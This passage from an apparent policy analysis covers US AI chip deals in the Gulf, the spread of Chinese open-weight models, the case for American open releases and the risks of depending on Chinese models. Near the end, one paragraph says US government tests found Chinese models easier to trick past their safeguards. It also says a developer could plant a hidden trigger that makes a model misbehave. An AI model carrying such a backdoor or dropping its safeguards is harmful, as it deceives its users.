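| United Arab Emirates | A five-gigawatt AI campus (May 2025) | Approval for up to 35,000 chips in 2025, then licence-free purchases by two companies from July 2026 |
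| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 (November 2026) | Agreement just announced |

The Saudi delivery figures come from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The later batch still depends on final agreements. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, plans to install 84 megawatts of computing, 50 of which will serve an unnamed American customer.

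The UAE has the best access to American AI chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reported the looser export rules in July 2026, 14 months after the two governments agreed on a framework. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 can buy advanced chips without licences until 6 April 2027. After that they must become American companies or apply for permission, but the rule does not explain how they would become American.

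The delays gave Washington time to demand safeguards. G42 has cut its ties with Huawei, and an American export control officer works with the Emirati authorities. But a customer who waits over a year for a decision may look for another supplier. Democrats in Congress have also asked whether an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business influenced the approvals.

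*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes a deal that reserves two-thirds of Qatar's chips for data centres that American companies will operate. The deal therefore exports American cloud services as well as hardware, and American operators can watch for Chinese users more easily than the US government can. The deal is awkward for the president, who had threatened three days earlier to tax American companies for building overseas.

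War is another risk to data centers in the Gulf. Attacks in March 2026 struck two of Amazon's facilities in the UAE, and in September the company said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its local zones. American chips in the Gulf add to the computing power available to American companies, but they are more exposed to attack than chips in Virginia.

### What Chinese companies can offer abroad

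Huawei can hardly match these deals because it cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand in China. It can still sell cloud services that need few advanced chips, such as storage and databases. It has run a cloud business in Saudi Arabia since 2023. Chan reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI services in emerging markets.

Chinese companies have used American chips for some of their larger projects abroad. The Internet Governance Project cites a report that ByteDance was working with a cloud company in Malaysia on systems containing about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. By the Commerce Department's measure, those chips have over 100 times the processing power that now triggers a licence requirement. The November rule could therefore limit what Chinese companies sell abroad as well as what they develop.

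They can also offer finished applications. *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says weather services in more than 40 countries have used a Chinese AI system for early warnings. A system like this can win goodwill with little compute.

Open-weight models need even less Chinese hardware. The developer trains a model once, and foreign users run it on their own chips, often Nvidia's, so a chip shortage in China does not stop them from using it.

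### Why Chinese open-weight models win users

The most obvious attraction of Chinese models is their price. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) gives DeepSeek's lowest price as 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Users can also adapt an open-weight model and keep confidential data on their own computers. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, and Airbnb uses Qwen heavily for customer service.

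Chinese models save users less money than their prices per token suggest. A South Korean study, described in Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, found that Chinese models' output cost about one thirty-fourth as much per token as the best models' output. Running a full benchmark test cost about a quarter as much, presumably because the Chinese models needed more tokens to finish the same work.

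The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a model marketplace. From 5 to 11 October 2026, Chinese models made up about 48 per cent of use there, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together made up 40.3 per cent. World Journal's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠* gives a much wider gap for the same week, with 86.7 trillion tokens for China and 19 trillion for the United States, out of 172 trillion.

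The American total there is almost certainly too low. The percentages seem to be shares of tokens, because DeepSeek's 24.5 per cent of 172 trillion would be 42 trillion, close to the 41 trillion that its leading model processed. On that basis, the three American companies processed about 69 trillion tokens. The country totals probably include only the top-ranked models. China's lead was moderate, smaller than the margin of more than four to one that those totals suggest.

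Even the better figure measures volume, not spending. If every Chinese token cost 15 cents per million and every American one $2, the American companies would have earned about 11 times as much from a smaller share of use. The real difference is smaller because American companies also sell cheap models. Free models further distort the comparison by adding volume but no spending, and in late October the third most used model was a free one from MiniMax.

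OpenRouter also attracts people who want to compare prices. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include that use or most use inside China. In mid-November OpenRouter's users sent Chinese models 119 trillion tokens in a week, less than 4 per cent of what China was using at home.

Download counts have different faults. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports over three billion downloads of Qwen in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. A later article in the same newspaper describes the three billion as Qwen's all-time total. Automated systems may also download the same file many times, so download counts don't measure the number of users.

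The South Korean study is more informative because it looked at what developers built. Of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3 per cent were based on Chinese models, up from 1.2 per cent in 2023, and 35.9 per cent were based on American ones. The study counts a hobbyist's experiment the same as a commercial product, but such a large change is hard to dismiss. Chinese models have become a common starting point for developers, even though American companies still earn most of the money.

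### Whether American companies should publish more models

Chan wants the government to offer financial or other incentives for American open-weight models, since companies that earn well from closed models have little reason to publish their best work. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia do release some open-weight models, and Nvidia benefits because people who run open models need chips.

Such a programme need not be expensive. A training run the size of Kimi K3's would take 10,000 H100s about two months and cost roughly $28 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Final runs accounted for 10 to 23 per cent of research compute at the developers Denain and Wu studied. If the same share applied here, the whole effort would need $120 million to $280 million of compute, plus salaries.

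The main argument against publication is that a company cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Chinese developers could build on its parameters, and criminals could remove its safeguards. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a simple model to ask whom a developer actually holds back by keeping a system closed. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ, its chance of having an equivalent system after t years is

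1 − e^(−λt)

Publishing raises that chance to one, so it adds e^(−λt). Commey's baseline values of λ are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software. After a year, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute anyway, so immediate publication adds 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders.

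That favours publication only if a defender's gain prevents at least nearly as much harm as an adversary's gain causes. Small-time criminals complicate the comparison because they might otherwise have no access and so gain the most. Commey assumed these baseline rates rather than measuring them. In the model, each policy from strict control to full release is best under some assumptions.

In competition with China, the capability of an openly released American model matters more than the general principle of openness. Chinese developers would learn little from a model that only matched their best open-weight model, and foreign users would gain an alternative. Publishing a model seven months ahead of China's could give away most of the American lead. A model with unusual cyber abilities, such as Mythos 5, would be a poor candidate for open release at either level.

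### Do users of Chinese models depend on China?

A company that sends its data to DeepSeek's own service relies on a Chinese supplier, which could raise prices, stop serving it or hand information to the authorities. The company could instead download the model's parameters, which it can keep using whatever Beijing or DeepSeek decides, or rent the same model from an American or European host.

In that respect, closed American models create more dependence. When Washington ordered Anthropic to shut out foreign users in June 2026, customers had no copy of the model to fall back on. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and that made it harder for customers to judge whether they could lose access again.

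If Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, users would have to keep one that was becoming outdated or switch to another supplier and repeat their testing and adaptation. Switching might take days for a simple chatbot, or months for a bank with hundreds of connected tools. China therefore has some leverage over users through its control of future versions, but almost none through the models they have already downloaded.

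Security is a more serious concern. Chan notes that US government tests found Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards. A developer could also train a model to behave badly when its input contains a secret trigger, and users would struggle to detect this by inspecting the model's parameters. There is no public evidence that a Chinese company has done this with a leading open-weight model. Chinese models may also give Beijing's version of politically sensitive events, which matters more in a school or news service than in invoice-sorting software.

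Chinese models could eventually create a stronger dependence through hardware. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips. If later models run best on Huawei's chips, countries that have built services on those models will have a reason to buy from Huawei once it has enough chips to export.
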